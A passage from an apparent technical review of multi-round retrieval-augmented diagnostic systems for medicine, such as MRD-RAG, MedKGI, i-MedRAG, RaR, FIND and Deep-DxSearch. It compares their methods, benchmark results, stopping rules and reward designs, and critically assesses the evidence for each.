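Four doctors, two in modern medicine and two in traditional Chinese medicine, also compared pairs of conversations. They judged 200 sampled cases, with Qwen2-7B as the base model and the invented histories as the index. Averaged across the doctors, MRD-RAG was preferred to no retrieval in 55 of every 100 cases, and no retrieval was preferred in 33.25. Against first-round retrieval, the doctors preferred MRD-RAG in 41.75 of every 100 cases and first-round retrieval in 23.75.

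This result is more convincing than the model's grades because clinicians also saw an improvement, but the improvement was uneven. In comparisons with first-round retrieval, the doctors had no preference about a third of the time, and almost a quarter of the time they preferred the system that searched only in the first round. They were choosing the better conversation, so a clear explanation or a sensible question may have influenced them as well as the diagnosis.

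The problem with the cases also affects the doctors' comparison. MM-Cases is over eight times the size of CMB-Clin, so if the researchers drew conversations from the two sets in proportion, almost 90 of the 100 modern-medicine cases were generated. A breakdown by case set would show whether doctors also preferred MRD-RAG on the independent cases.

These scores and judgments come from the first version of the paper, published in April 2025. Sun and colleagues later revised it under the title *The Multi-Round Diagnostic RAG Framework for Emulating Clinical Reasoning*. The revision introduces a knowledge graph, DiagnosGraph, which covers as many diseases as the first version's encyclopedia entries. In the new abstract, they report that the system improves diagnosis on four benchmarks, with physicians as evaluators, but they give no scores. The first version's scores may not apply to the revised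 system.

### How many candidates to compare

Chen and colleagues tested retrieving 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 diseases on 200 randomly chosen cases. The grader's score was highest with 5.

The score was much lower with a single candidate than at any other setting. The one disease retrieved is usually wrong, at least early in the conversation, and the analyzer has nothing to compare it with. If the only disease described is an underactive thyroid, the model is likely to ask about thyroid symptoms. Above five candidates, the additional diseases were mostly irrelevant, and the researchers think these additions made it harder for the analyzer to identify the differences that mattered.

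Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MedKGI*, also found that accuracy peaked at five candidates, with a different system and different cases. Five is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the best number probably depends on the search and the model. A better index needs fewer candidates to include the right disease, and a model that handles long text well can probably compare more of them. Wang and colleagues recommend testing several values on a small sample.

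### Calculating which question to ask

In MRD-RAG, the language model chooses the next question itself, whereas MedKGI calculates which question should be most informative. MedKGI uses PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph with about 17,000 diseases and 1,300 symptoms. In each round, the language model proposes a differential diagnosis, and the software finds those diseases and their linked symptoms in the graph. It then ranks the symptoms by information gain, which is how much asking about each one should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

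The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ P(Dᵢ) log₂ P(Dᵢ)

where P(Dᵢ) is the probability of disease i. Entropy is zero when one disease is certain, and it is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. The information gain from asking about symptom s is

IG(s) = H − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

Suppose Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are equally likely in the tired, dizzy woman, so that H is 1 bit. If both diseases cause tiredness in 90% of patients, asking about tiredness leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the gain is 0 bits. Now suppose that 80% of patients with Addison's disease have darker skin and nobody with an underactive thyroid does. If the system asks about darker skin, there is a 40% chance of a "yes", which would confirm Addison's disease. A "no" would lower the probability of Addison's disease to one in six, leaving 0.65 bits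 of uncertainty. The gain is 1 − (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65), or 0.61 bits, so the system should ask about her skin.

MedKGI's calculation uses crude probabilities. PrimeKG links diseases to symptoms, but Wang and colleagues do not use data on how often each symptom occurs. Instead, they divide the probability evenly among all the symptoms linked to a disease. If the graph lists 10 symptoms for Addison's disease and 40 for an underactive thyroid, each symptom gets a probability of 10% for Addison's and 2.5% for an underactive thyroid. Tiredness would then favour Addison's four to one, only because its list is shorter. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption and their treatment of symptoms as independent of each other can both lead to poor questions.

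MedKGI performed well in spite of this. Wang and colleagues tested it on conversations based on cases from MedQA, the set of exam-style questions. A simulated patient described the symptoms, another model supplied test results, and the system could ask up to 20 questions. With Qwen3-8B as the base model:

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Average dialogue rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.81% | 9.11 |
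| Without the structured patient record | 57.55% | 12.09 |
| Symptoms chosen by number of links in the graph | 47.17% | 17.47 |
| Without the knowledge graph | 44.34% | 13.44 |
| Symptoms chosen at random | 31.13% | 19.25 |

The version that chose symptoms at random did worse than the one with no graph. Access to medical knowledge was evidently not enough, and could even be harmful when it led to pointless questions. The patient record, a running summary of confirmed symptoms, history and test results, was also useful. The system tracks which symptoms the patient has and which the patient has denied. A record like this would also solve MRD-RAG's problem with answers such as "Yes, a bit".

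The drop of 25 percentage points without the graph exaggerates what retrieval contributes, because a system built around the graph can do worse than an ordinary chatbot once the graph is removed. Wang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B in AgentClinic, a standard set-up in which the model simply converses with the simulated patient, and it was right in 59.43% of cases. The full system scored about 10 points higher than this more realistic baseline. The percentages correspond to a test set of 106 cases, so the full system got 11 more cases right.

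The gain also depended heavily on the base model. On the same cases, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 50.00% in AgentClinic to 53.77% in MedKGI. On cases from a Chinese benchmark, Qwen3-8B rose from 58.28% to 68.21%, while Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 59.60% to 60.26%, a gain of probably one case. A method that helps one small model may not help another of the same size.

Other systems use the same general approach with different sources of knowledge. *Ask Patients with Patience* (2025) describes a system that reasons from medical guidelines and chooses questions by a related statistical method, Bayesian active learning. Its abstract reports better diagnostic accuracy and lower uncertainty than systems that answer at once or hold an ordinary conversation, in tests with simulated patients based on real consultations. Chen and colleagues describe a system, DrHouse, that adds sensor data, which doesn't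 depend on what the patient remembers or thinks to mention.

*A Smart Multimodal Healthcare Copilot with Powerful LLM Reasoning* (2025) presents a working demonstration of MedRAG, the system by Zhao and colleagues. MedRAG clusters the diseases in a hospital's records into categories and subcategories according to their symptoms. GPT-4o then adds features that distinguish the diseases within each subcategory. For a new patient, the system finds the closest subcategory and gives the language model those distinguishing features, together with similar patients' records. If the case remains ambiguous, the system proposes follow-up questions.

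This structure addresses the problem of look-alike diseases because the graph already contains the features that separate them. It also has two risks. If the system picks the wrong subcategory, the model receives a comparison of the wrong diseases. GPT-4o can also make mistakes about rare diseases, which would enter the knowledge base as if they were facts.

### When the patient is vague

The search depends on what the patient says, and real patients often describe their symptoms badly. In *Thinking Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) criticise earlier work on retrieval during conversations, including MRD-RAG, for assuming that patients give plenty of information from the start. The criticism is partly fair, since the man with the insulinoma opened with a medical term and five symptoms even though Chen and colleagues had told their simulated patient to hold information back.

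Won and colleagues based their simulated patients on emergency department records and instructed them to be vague about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it better or worse. For example, a patient might say only that their belly feels weird. The researchers also built a knowledge graph of 338 diseases from the decision trees in medical textbooks. Textbooks present each disease separately, but the graph connects diseases through shared symptoms, causes and risk factors, so software can move from one symptom to all the diseases that might explain it.

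In each dialogue round, a small trained model estimates the probability of every disease in the graph from the conversation so far. In the best configuration, the software starts with the two most likely diseases and follows the graph's links to their features, then to other diseases that share those features, and finally to the features of those other diseases. It drops competing diseases with a very low estimated probability. A second language model receives the result as plain sentences, such as "Disease A causes Symptom B", and generates either a question or a diagnosis.

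Following shared features through the graph gives the system a chance to recover from a wrong initial guess. At the end of the conversation, the correct disease was one of the two starting points in about 26% of cases, but was somewhere in the collected part of the graph in about 56%.

Won and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4.1-mini on 275 patients. Accuracy here is the share of the patients' true diagnoses that the model ranked first. The highest possible score is 95.8%, because 23 patients had two diagnoses and only one could be ranked first.

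| Version | Accuracy | Average dialogue rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.2% | 7.5 |
| Graph search starting from the patient's symptoms | 21.8% | 15.3 |
| Graph search starting from predicted diseases | 24.3% | 14.1 |

The graph raised accuracy by more than half, but the conversations also became twice as long, so some of the gain may have come from the extra answers. Testing this would have required running the model without retrieval for about 15 rounds. The method in the last row has another advantage, because its disease-prediction model was trained on other patients from the same hospital database and may have learned which diagnoses are common there.

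However, longer conversations did not always produce better results. With the same graph and disease predictions, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 37 rounds and reached 18.7% accuracy, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 9.4 rounds and reached 26.7%. Won and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on generated conversations that used the graph. Its accuracy rose from 17.3% to 25.0%, and its conversations shortened from 12.4 rounds to 6.9. A model can evidently learn to use retrieved knowledge more efficiently, although the training conversations came from a model that already knew the correct diagnosis.

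The researchers also adapted an earlier system, Chain-of-Diagnosis, which retrieves candidate diseases and stops once its confidence passes a fixed threshold. The adapted version gave a diagnosis after an average of two rounds and was right only 10.6% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a version of the same system continued for 12 or 13 rounds. The two groups used different models and cases, but the difference suggests that premature commitment (diagnosing before obtaining the findings needed to decide) can depend as much on how a developer sets up a system as on its basic design.

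The best accuracy in this study was only about one in four. The task was harder than those that Chen and Wang set, because many emergency diagnoses depend on an examination or a scan, and these patients could only talk. But the researchers kept only the roughly 28% of patient records whose diagnoses they could match to a disease in the graph, and many patients in an actual emergency department would have conditions that the graph doesn't cover.

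Four physicians also tested the trained system by playing patients in 20 conversations. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its questions 4.25 for resemblance to a real consultation but only 3.5 for being necessary to the diagnosis. They noted that it sometimes failed to follow up on medical history or red flags, symptoms that can signal a dangerous illness.

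## Searching several times on one written case

Sometimes the system cannot question a patient and has to work with the findings in a written case, such as a referral letter or an exam question. One search may still not be enough, because the answer to one question often determines what to look up next. For example, a system asked to recommend a treatment has to identify the disease before it can search for how to treat it.

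### The i-MedRAG loop

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, introduced i-MedRAG, an early medical system of this kind. The language model writes its own queries and uses the results to write better ones. The developer sets the number of search rounds, m, and the number of queries in each round, n. The system then works as follows:

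1. The model reads the case and writes n queries.
2. For each query, the retriever fetches the best-matching passages, and the model writes an answer based on them.
3. The software adds each query and its answer to a set of notes.
4. The model reads the case and the notes and writes n new queries. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the system has completed m rounds.
5. The model reads the case and all the notes and gives its final answer.

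The final prompt contains the notes but not the passages. Xiong and colleagues chose this design because the passages from many searches might exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. But a mistake in step 2 enters the notes as fact, and the model can no longer check it against the original text. A developer could store the passages alongside the notes so that a clinician can check the notes against them.

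Each round takes one model call to write the queries and n calls to answer them. The final answer takes one more:

calls = m(n + 1) + 1

Four rounds of three queries therefore need 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 model calls and 12 searches, compared with one of each for single-pass retrieval. The answers within a round don't depend on each other, so the model can generate them in parallel. With enough computing capacity, the 17 calls take about as long as nine calls made one after another.

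### Finding the drug before its mechanism

One exam question describes a 67-year-old man who started chemotherapy for bladder cancer a week ago. His ears have been ringing for two days, and a test shows hearing loss. The question asks how the drug that caused these symptoms works against the cancer, but it doesn't name the drug.

Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 chose "generation of free radicals", which is a plausible cause of hearing damage but the wrong answer. With single-pass retrieval, it declined to answer because neither the question nor the passages identified the drug. i-MedRAG used four rounds with one query each, which takes nine model calls:

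| Round | Query, in short | Answer based on the passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the chemotherapy drug for this cancer work? | Not found |
| 2 | What side effects do these drugs have? | Several, including low blood counts, painful urination and skin reactions, but not hearing loss |
| 3 | Which of these drugs can cause hearing loss? | Cisplatin |
| 4 | How does cisplatin work? | It binds to DNA and cross-links the strands |

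The model then correctly chose "cross-linking of DNA". It needed the answer to the third query to write the fourth, which is the best argument for searching in rounds.

The second answer was probably about the wrong drugs. Painful urination and skin reactions are typical of treatments that doctors put directly into the bladder, whereas cisplatin goes into a vein. This did no harm because the next query returned to the hearing loss, a finding from the case itself. If the model had followed up on the skin reactions, it could have chosen the wrong drug.

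The question also gives the diagnosis and tests pharmacology, but another of the paper's examples is closer to diagnosis. A 52-year-old woman has a fever, worsening abdominal cramps and tenderness on the lower left side, and the model has to choose the next test. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B chose a stool test for the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, and with single-pass retrieval it chose a pelvic ultrasound. With i-MedRAG, it first looked up the features of *C. difficile* infection and of diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. It then looked up how diverticulitis appears on a CT scan and correctly chose a CT scan as the next test.

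Comparing two candidate diseases before choosing a test is sensible, but the model's queries used the same words as the answer options, which mentioned *C. difficile* and a "CT scan of the abdomen with contrast". The options probably influenced what it searched for, and a real case doesn't come with answer options.

### What i-MedRAG added on exam questions

Xiong and colleagues tested the system on MedQA and on MMLU-Med, a set of mostly simpler questions on subjects such as anatomy and genetics. The system searched textbooks and StatPearls, an online clinical reference. The researchers chose the number of rounds and queries using 100 separate questions. Their single-pass system, MedRAG, is unrelated to the MedRAG of Zhao and colleagues.

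| Model and question set | No retrieval | Single-pass retrieval | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 65.04% | 66.61% | 69.68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 64.73% | 66.54% | 73.61% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU-Med | 72.91% | 75.48% | 75.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Med | 77.23% | 78.05% | 78.42% |

The i-MedRAG paper gives Llama's MedQA score as 75.02% in its text but 73.61% in its results table. Even by the lower figure, Llama answered about 90 more of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly with i-MedRAG than with single-pass retrieval. GPT-3.5 answered about 39 more correctly. On MMLU-Med, both models gained 0.37 points, or about four questions.

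The two sets also differed in how many rounds were useful. Accuracy on MedQA tended to rise with more rounds, and writing more queries per round made it rise faster and level off sooner. On MMLU-Med, accuracy levelled off or started to fall after one or two rounds. When a question needs only one fact, further searches probably add little except distracting text. The best settings varied between models, so developers have to tune them on cases like those the system will handle.

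The size of i-MedRAG's gain on MedQA depends heavily on the baseline. Xiong and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 without retrieval at 65.04%, while an earlier study had measured it at 50.82%. Differences in the prompt or the model version could explain the gap. Comparing i-MedRAG with the older figure would overstate its gain as 19 points, when it gained less than five over Xiong and colleagues' own baseline.

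GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B are old models, and the gains may not carry over to newer ones. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) tested i-MedRAG on MedQA with five more recent models. i-MedRAG beat single-pass retrieval only with Kimi K2, by 0.24 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 74.78% with i-MedRAG, 77.14% with single-pass retrieval and 77.53% without retrieval. With DeepSeek, i-MedRAG processed about 21,500 tokens per question, 30 times as many as without retrieval.

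This rerun may not have followed the original method exactly. Huang, Chen and Cheng report three model calls and nine searches per question, in three rounds. Three rounds of three queries should take 13 calls, so their version may have skipped the separate answers in step 2. They were also comparing i-MedRAG with their own system, SEMA-RAG.

SEMA-RAG's results suggest that newer models can still benefit from several rounds. With DeepSeek-V3.1, SEMA-RAG scored 83.58% when limited to one search round and 89.95% when it could run a second. In one example, a man in hospital after a stroke develops pneumonia on the seventh day. The single-pass system retrieved text about pneumonia caught outside hospital and chose the wrong bacterium. SEMA-RAG's first search had the same gap, but the model identified that the passages didn't distinguish infections by length of hospital stay. A second search on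 hospital-acquired pneumonia led it to the right answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*, without any new information about the patient.

### Better evidence or more thinking

To separate the effect of retrieval from that of extra reasoning, a developer can run the same kind of loop without retrieval. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflict to Consensus*, did this for their system, MA-RAG. In each round, MA-RAG's model writes several candidate answers and turns the disagreements between them into search queries. It then tries again with the new passages and its earlier answers, ranked by estimated quality. The researchers added these parts one at a time and averaged accuracy over seven sets of medical questions:

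| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Repeated revision without retrieval | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| With retrieval added | 60.6% | 69.1% |
| With ranking of earlier answers added | 62.2% | 70.2% |

The smaller model gained 6.8 points, of which 3.3 came from revising answers without looking anything up. Retrieval added 1.9 points, and ranking the earlier answers added the rest. The pattern was similar for the larger model.

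Xiong and colleagues did not test i-MedRAG with the model answering its own queries from memory instead of from retrieved text, so some of its advantage over single-pass retrieval may come from breaking the question into parts. This test would be easy to run because the rest of the loop stays the same. If accuracy barely dropped, the knowledge base would be contributing little.

MA-RAG also gained very little from later rounds. With Qwen3-8B, its average accuracy was 57.5% with one round, 61.5% with up to two, 62.1% with up to four and 62.2% with up to eight.

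Other developers have kept i-MedRAG's loop and changed the search inside it. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-IR*, search a knowledge graph and an index of embeddings for each query, then combine the two rankings. Each passage d gets the score

score(d) = 1/(η + rank in graph search) + 1/(η + rank in embedding search)

where η is a constant that limits the influence of the very top ranks. If η is 60, a passage that comes third in both searches scores 0.032, and one that comes first in one search but hundredth in the other scores 0.023. The formula therefore favours passages that both methods rank highly. Developers can also train a model to search, as *Med-R³* does (*Med-R³*, 2025), instead of relying on prompts.

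### MedVRAG: searching page images with a memory

Extracting the text from a medical article can scramble its tables, so MedVRAG searches pictures of whole pages instead. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) built its index from about 350,000 pages of some 18,000 open-access articles.

The system represents each page by about 100 vectors, one for each small area of the image, and the query by one vector per token. If the query has a vectors q and the page has b vectors v, their match is

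S = (1/a) Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · vⱼ) + (1/b) Σⱼ maxᵢ (qᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term finds the best-matching area of the page for each query token and averages the results. The second finds the best-matching token for each area of the page, which lowers the score of pages that are mostly about something else.

This search selects 2,000 pages. A language model reads short summaries of them and keeps the best 100. A vision-language model then reads the top ten pages as images, along with the top 20 summaries. It either answers, or writes a new query along with notes on what it has found. The notes go into a memory that the model reads in the next round, with each finding labelled with the round that produced it. The model must answer by the third round.

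Chen, Shi and colleagues used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to measure how much each part contributed, and averaged the results over MedQA, MMLU-Med and two other question sets.

| Version | MedQA | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| One round, text passages | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| One round, page images | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| Up to three rounds, no memory | 77.6% | 77.6% |
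| Up to three rounds, with memory | 79.4% | 78.6% |

On MedQA, further rounds and the memory together added 3.6 points, about as much as the first text search had added. Removing the memory halved that gain, perhaps because useful findings were lost when new pages replaced the old ones. But each version ran only once, and one point on MedQA is about 13 questions. The researchers describe the one-point average gains from page images and memory as suggestive. They did not test i-MedRAG with the same model, so the results don't show which of the two methods is better.

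MedVRAG, like MA-RAG, got most of its benefit from the early rounds. It answered 57.7% of the MedQA questions after one round, 27.1% after two and 15.2% after three. The second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors left by the first, and the third about 2.5%. Each round took about 16 seconds on four high-end graphics processors. Stopping after two rounds would keep about three-quarters of the corrections and cut the longest wait from about 48 seconds to 32.

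Across the four sets, accuracy was 81.0% on questions that took one round and 70.2% on those that took three. The model continued to further rounds on questions that were harder for it, so the gap doesn't show that the extra rounds lowered accuracy. To measure their effect directly, the researchers would have to make the model answer the three-round questions after one round.

However, extra rounds carry the risk that a new query will drift off topic. One rater sorted the full system's MedQA errors by cause and attributed about 15% to this drift. In about 36%, no relevant page reached the top 100, though one might have been in the wider results. In another 20%, the summary filter discarded a relevant page, and in the remaining 30% or so, the model misread one.

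MedVRAG's published example shows that it can be hard to tell what a second search contributes. The question asks which side effect to monitor in a woman taking hydroxychloroquine for lupus. The first round found pages on the drug's uses and doses but nothing on monitoring. The model then searched for "hydroxychloroquine retinal toxicity ophthalmologic screening guidelines", found a monitoring schedule and answered "retinal toxicity". That answer was already in the search query, so the model had evidently generated it before finding the evidence. The second search was valuable because it gave a clinician something to check, but the model might have answered correctly without it.

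### RaR: one search module for each possible answer

A model that writes its own queries may look only for evidence about the answer it already favours. The radiology system RaR reduces this risk by researching every answer option separately. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, built it from several cooperating parts:

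1. A language model, Mistral Large, reduces the question to its key clinical terms.
2. A supervisor module plans a report with one section per answer option and assigns each option to a search module.
3. Each search module looks up its option on Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site. It searches for the option alone, then for the option together with findings from the case. If the results are poor, it simplifies the query or tries synonyms, and after four failed attempts it records that it found too little.
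4. The search module writes a section on the evidence for and against its option, with links to the sources.
5. The supervisor combines the sections into a report with a neutral conclusion.
6. The model under test reads the question and the report and chooses an answer.

GPT-4o-mini performs steps 2 to 5, whichever model is being tested. Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on 104 radiology questions, which described the images in words. Mean accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with single-pass retrieval and 75% with RaR. Small and mid-sized models gained most, and the largest gained little. The average time per question rose from 54 seconds without retrieval to 324 seconds with RaR.

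The six-point advantage over single-pass retrieval can't be attributed to repeated searching alone. The single-pass system used an older model, GPT-3.5, to choose its search terms, and it did not search for each answer option. It gave the models being tested three raw passages instead of an organised report. Its prompt also allowed them to answer "I don't know", which was marked as wrong.

Accuracy rose most on the questions for which retrieval found relevant material, which is better evidence that the retrieved content helped. A radiologist judged the material relevant for 48 of the 104 questions, under a strict rule that excluded anything with incorrect or off-topic content. On those 48, mean accuracy rose from 68% without retrieval to 81% with RaR. The overall averages imply a rise of only about four points on the other 56. If the gain came mainly from the extra processing, it should have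 been more even across the two groups.

The same radiologist answered 51% of the questions correctly without help and 68% with RaR's reports, which suggests that the reports contain information useful to people as well as to models. But only one person took part, and some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions a second time. Wind and colleagues also state that this radiologist could not see the models' answers or the correct ones during the study, yet they describe the same person reviewing RaR's answers for correctness, so it is unclear how well they kept the two tasks separate.

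A repeat of the test used 65 new questions written for German radiology board preparation. RaR raised the models' mean accuracy from 81% without retrieval to 88%. The retrieved material was relevant for 74% of these questions, perhaps because their wording was closer to that of a reference work. The radiologist improved from 74% to 85%, but with so few questions the difference was not statistically significant.

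The helpers make the results for small models hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini planned the searches, chose the sources and weighed the long articles, so a model with three billion parameters did not have to. Some of the small model's gain may therefore come from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers did not test how well GPT-4o-mini answers the questions by itself. A hospital that used RaR with a small model to keep patient data on its own computers would also have to replace the helpers with local models, and the published scores don't show how well that would work.

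RaR also depends on having the right answer among the options. The questions came with four or five options, so a search module always investigated the correct one. In practice, a model would first have to write the differential diagnosis, and if it left out Addison's disease, no module would search for it. Wind and colleagues intend RaR for open questions too, but tested it only on multiple choice.

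Even a complete list would not make up for missing findings. If RaR had only the tired, dizzy woman's first message, it would compile a balanced, well-sourced report that could not distinguish between the candidates, and the system would still need to ask her a question.

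## Deciding when to search, when to ask and when to stop

After each step, a diagnostic system may be able to search its knowledge base, ask the patient a question, order a test, give a diagnosis or defer, which means passing the case to a clinician without a diagnosis. Even with a good search tool, the system might keep searching for information about diseases when it should be asking about the patient, or give a diagnosis when one more answer would have changed it. Developers can set fixed limits, train a small classifier to make part of the choice, or train the language model itself by rewarding good sequences of actions.

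### When the next step should be a question

Suppose a man has had palpitations, tiredness and a tight chest for a week, and his tests point to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The system rates a virus and rheumatic fever, which follows a bacterial throat infection, as equally likely causes. *FIND* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a database entry that lists how the two differ. Patients with the rheumatic form often have arthritis in several joints.

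One search is useful here because it gives the system something to ask about. A second search would add little, since searching can't reveal whether this man's joints hurt. If the system diagnoses now, it has a 50% chance of being right.

Suppose 70% of patients with the rheumatic form have painful, swollen joints, compared with 10% of those with the viral form (both figures are invented). The chance that he answers "yes" is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. If he does, the rheumatic form is 87.5% likely; if he answers "no", the viral form is 75% likely. If the system then chooses the more likely form, it will be right in 0.4 × 87.5% + 0.6 × 75% = 80% of cases, up from 50% without the question.

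A blood test for antibodies to the bacterium might raise them further, but it takes time and money. Ideally, a system should stop when even the best remaining step wouldn't improve the diagnosis enough to justify the time and money. But reliable probabilities are rarely available, so developers use cruder rules.

### Fixed limits

The simplest stopping rule is a maximum number of steps, such as MRD-RAG's three dialogue rounds. It needs no training and makes the cost and the longest wait predictable. But a limit that suits simple cases may stop the process too early in complicated ones.

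A maximum also leaves most of the decision to the language model, which can stop earlier. MRD-RAG's check before each search, for instance, is just a prompt. How well this works depends on how accurately the model identifies gaps in its knowledge, and Jia and colleagues point out that language models tend to be overconfident.

### Estimating whether a record is complete

Adaptive retrieval means searching only when a case seems to need it. Jia and colleagues' method, FIND, also known as ICA-RAG, makes this decision for written records. A small classifier labels each sentence A (critical to the diagnosis), B (useful as a search query) or C (unimportant). The software then computes a completeness score:

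completeness = (1.0 × A + 0.5 × B + 0.1 × C) / n

where A, B and C are the numbers of sentences with each label and n is the total. Above 0.3, the language model diagnoses without searching. At lower scores, the system searches with the A and B sentences and discards any retrieved documents that don't fit the patient. Below 0.1, it also warns that the record may contain too little information.

Jia and colleagues created the training labels by masking, which meant removing one sentence at a time from 516 records and having a language model diagnose each record with and without it. If the model was right with the full record but wrong without the sentence, they labelled the sentence A. If the model was wrong even with the full record, they used the sentence as a search query and labelled it B if the search found the correct disease and C if it didn't. This avoids paying doctors to label sentences,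 but it mislabels sentences when a record repeats information. Removing a critical symptom from one paragraph doesn't change the diagnosis if the symptom also appears in another. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to check the labels by hand.

Adding normal findings to a record can trigger a search. A ten-sentence record with two A, two B and six C sentences scores 0.36, so the system doesn't search. Ten more sentences about normal findings would lower the score to 0.23 and trigger a search, although the record would contain the same clues. The published settings also prevent the warning from working, because a record of only C sentences still scores 0.1. The paper's examples must have used different thresholds, since one record triggers a search at 0.47 and another triggers a warning at 0.27. A developer would have to set new thresholds.

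Jia and colleagues tested the method on three sets of Chinese medical records, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. The table gives F1 scores, which are higher when the method finds more of a patient's diagnoses and adds fewer wrong ones.

| Method | CMEMR | ClinicalBench | CMB-Clin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt without retrieval | 48.84 | 38.46 | 54.83 |
| LongRAG, which always searches | 49.07 | 39.25 | 51.81 |
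| Adaptive-RAG, which classifies the whole input | 49.27 | 38.04 | 53.44 |
| FIND | 50.88 | 40.79 | 53.53 |

FIND beat the best prompt without retrieval by about two points on the two larger sets and lost to it on the small CMB-Clin set. The decision not to search seems to matter most. When FIND had to search on every CMEMR record, its score fell to 48.07, slightly below the same model's score with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and no retrieval.

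FIND can't ask questions, which limits what it can do about an incomplete record. In one of its examples, a patient has had pain in both knees for eight years, and the record contains little else of use. The system searched, found an entry on inflammation of the joint lining and wrongly gave that as the diagnosis. If the patient is available, a low completeness score is a better reason to ask a question than to search.

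### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a score called a reward. Training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The resulting way of choosing actions is called a policy. In a common version, the model attempts the same case several times, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the average for those attempts.

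The obvious reward is one point for a correct diagnosis, but this gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit. If the model orders a pointless test or runs a needless search and then happens to name the right disease, training reinforces the unnecessary step along with the answer. A model that guesses correctly right away also gets the full reward.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, measured this effect in a system that orders tests but doesn't search medical texts. A second model generated the test results. Rewarding only the diagnosis raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 16.9% to 60.4%. Adding a reward for relevant tests raised it only to 61.5%, but the F1 score for its choice of tests rose from 32.8 to 43.9. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate even though one chooses tests much better.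 The second model might have hidden this difference because, unlike a real laboratory, it had access to each patient's diagnosis, so even a poorly chosen test could have returned a revealing result.

### Deep-DxSearch: rewarding the evidence

Deep-DxSearch, first released in August 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to search. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the model a written case and five possible actions. The model can reason about the evidence so far, look up a disease's typical symptoms in guidelines, match the patient to similar cases among about 155,000 past records, search the literature, or make a diagnosis, which ends the case.

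The reward has three main parts:

- **Matching:** 0.5 if a retrieved patient has the correct diagnosis, minus 0.1 for each matching search, up to 0.3. The model gets nothing for this part if it repeats a search without changing at least two symptoms.
- **Literature:** the cube root of the share of words in the correct diagnosis that appear among the retrieved disease names, so that even a partial match earns a fair amount.
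- **Diagnosis:** 0.2, plus up to 0.6 for similarity to the correct answer, plus the matching score.

In the last stage of training, the software adds these up with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. It sets the total to zero if the output breaks the required format, and reduces it if the model uses the same sequence of actions too often. The formula gives these rewards for three possible attempts:

| Attempt | Matching | Literature | Diagnosis | Total |
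|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching searches and a literature search find the disease; correct diagnosis | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| The same searches; completely wrong diagnosis | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| No searches; correct diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

A correct diagnosis without good searches earns little reward, and a wrong one after good searches earns almost twice as much. This is a strange incentive for a diagnostic system, but it seems to have helped in training. When Zheng and colleagues rewarded only the final diagnosis, the model learned to finish in about three steps. The full version took more than 5.5 steps and was 13.7% more accurate. Removing the evidence rewards lowered scores by 6.6 points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the reward.

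The researchers also removed the sources of knowledge one after another. Removing past patient records caused the largest losses for both groups of diseases, 5.5 points on common diseases and 4.1 on rare ones. Guidelines contributed more for rare diseases, while the literature contributed more for common ones.

With MedGemma-27B as the base model, Deep-DxSearch ranked the correct disease first in 42.2% of common-disease cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-4o alone and 24.0% for GPT-4o with the same knowledge base. The effect of training is clearer when the model and search tools stay the same. On MedDialog, a set of online consultations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.0% without retrieval, 19.6% with retrieval but no training, and 49.3% with retrieval after training.

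But the model had trained on other cases from MedDialog and might have learned which diagnoses are common there. On rare-disease cases from a hospital that supplied no training cases, Baichuan-M2 improved from 35.8% with untrained retrieval to 39.3% with training. Across all the tests, Zheng and colleagues report average gains over untrained retrieval of 29.7% on familiar sources and 9.7% on new ones. A hospital considering such a system should expect a gain closer to the smaller figure, unless it can train the system on its own records.

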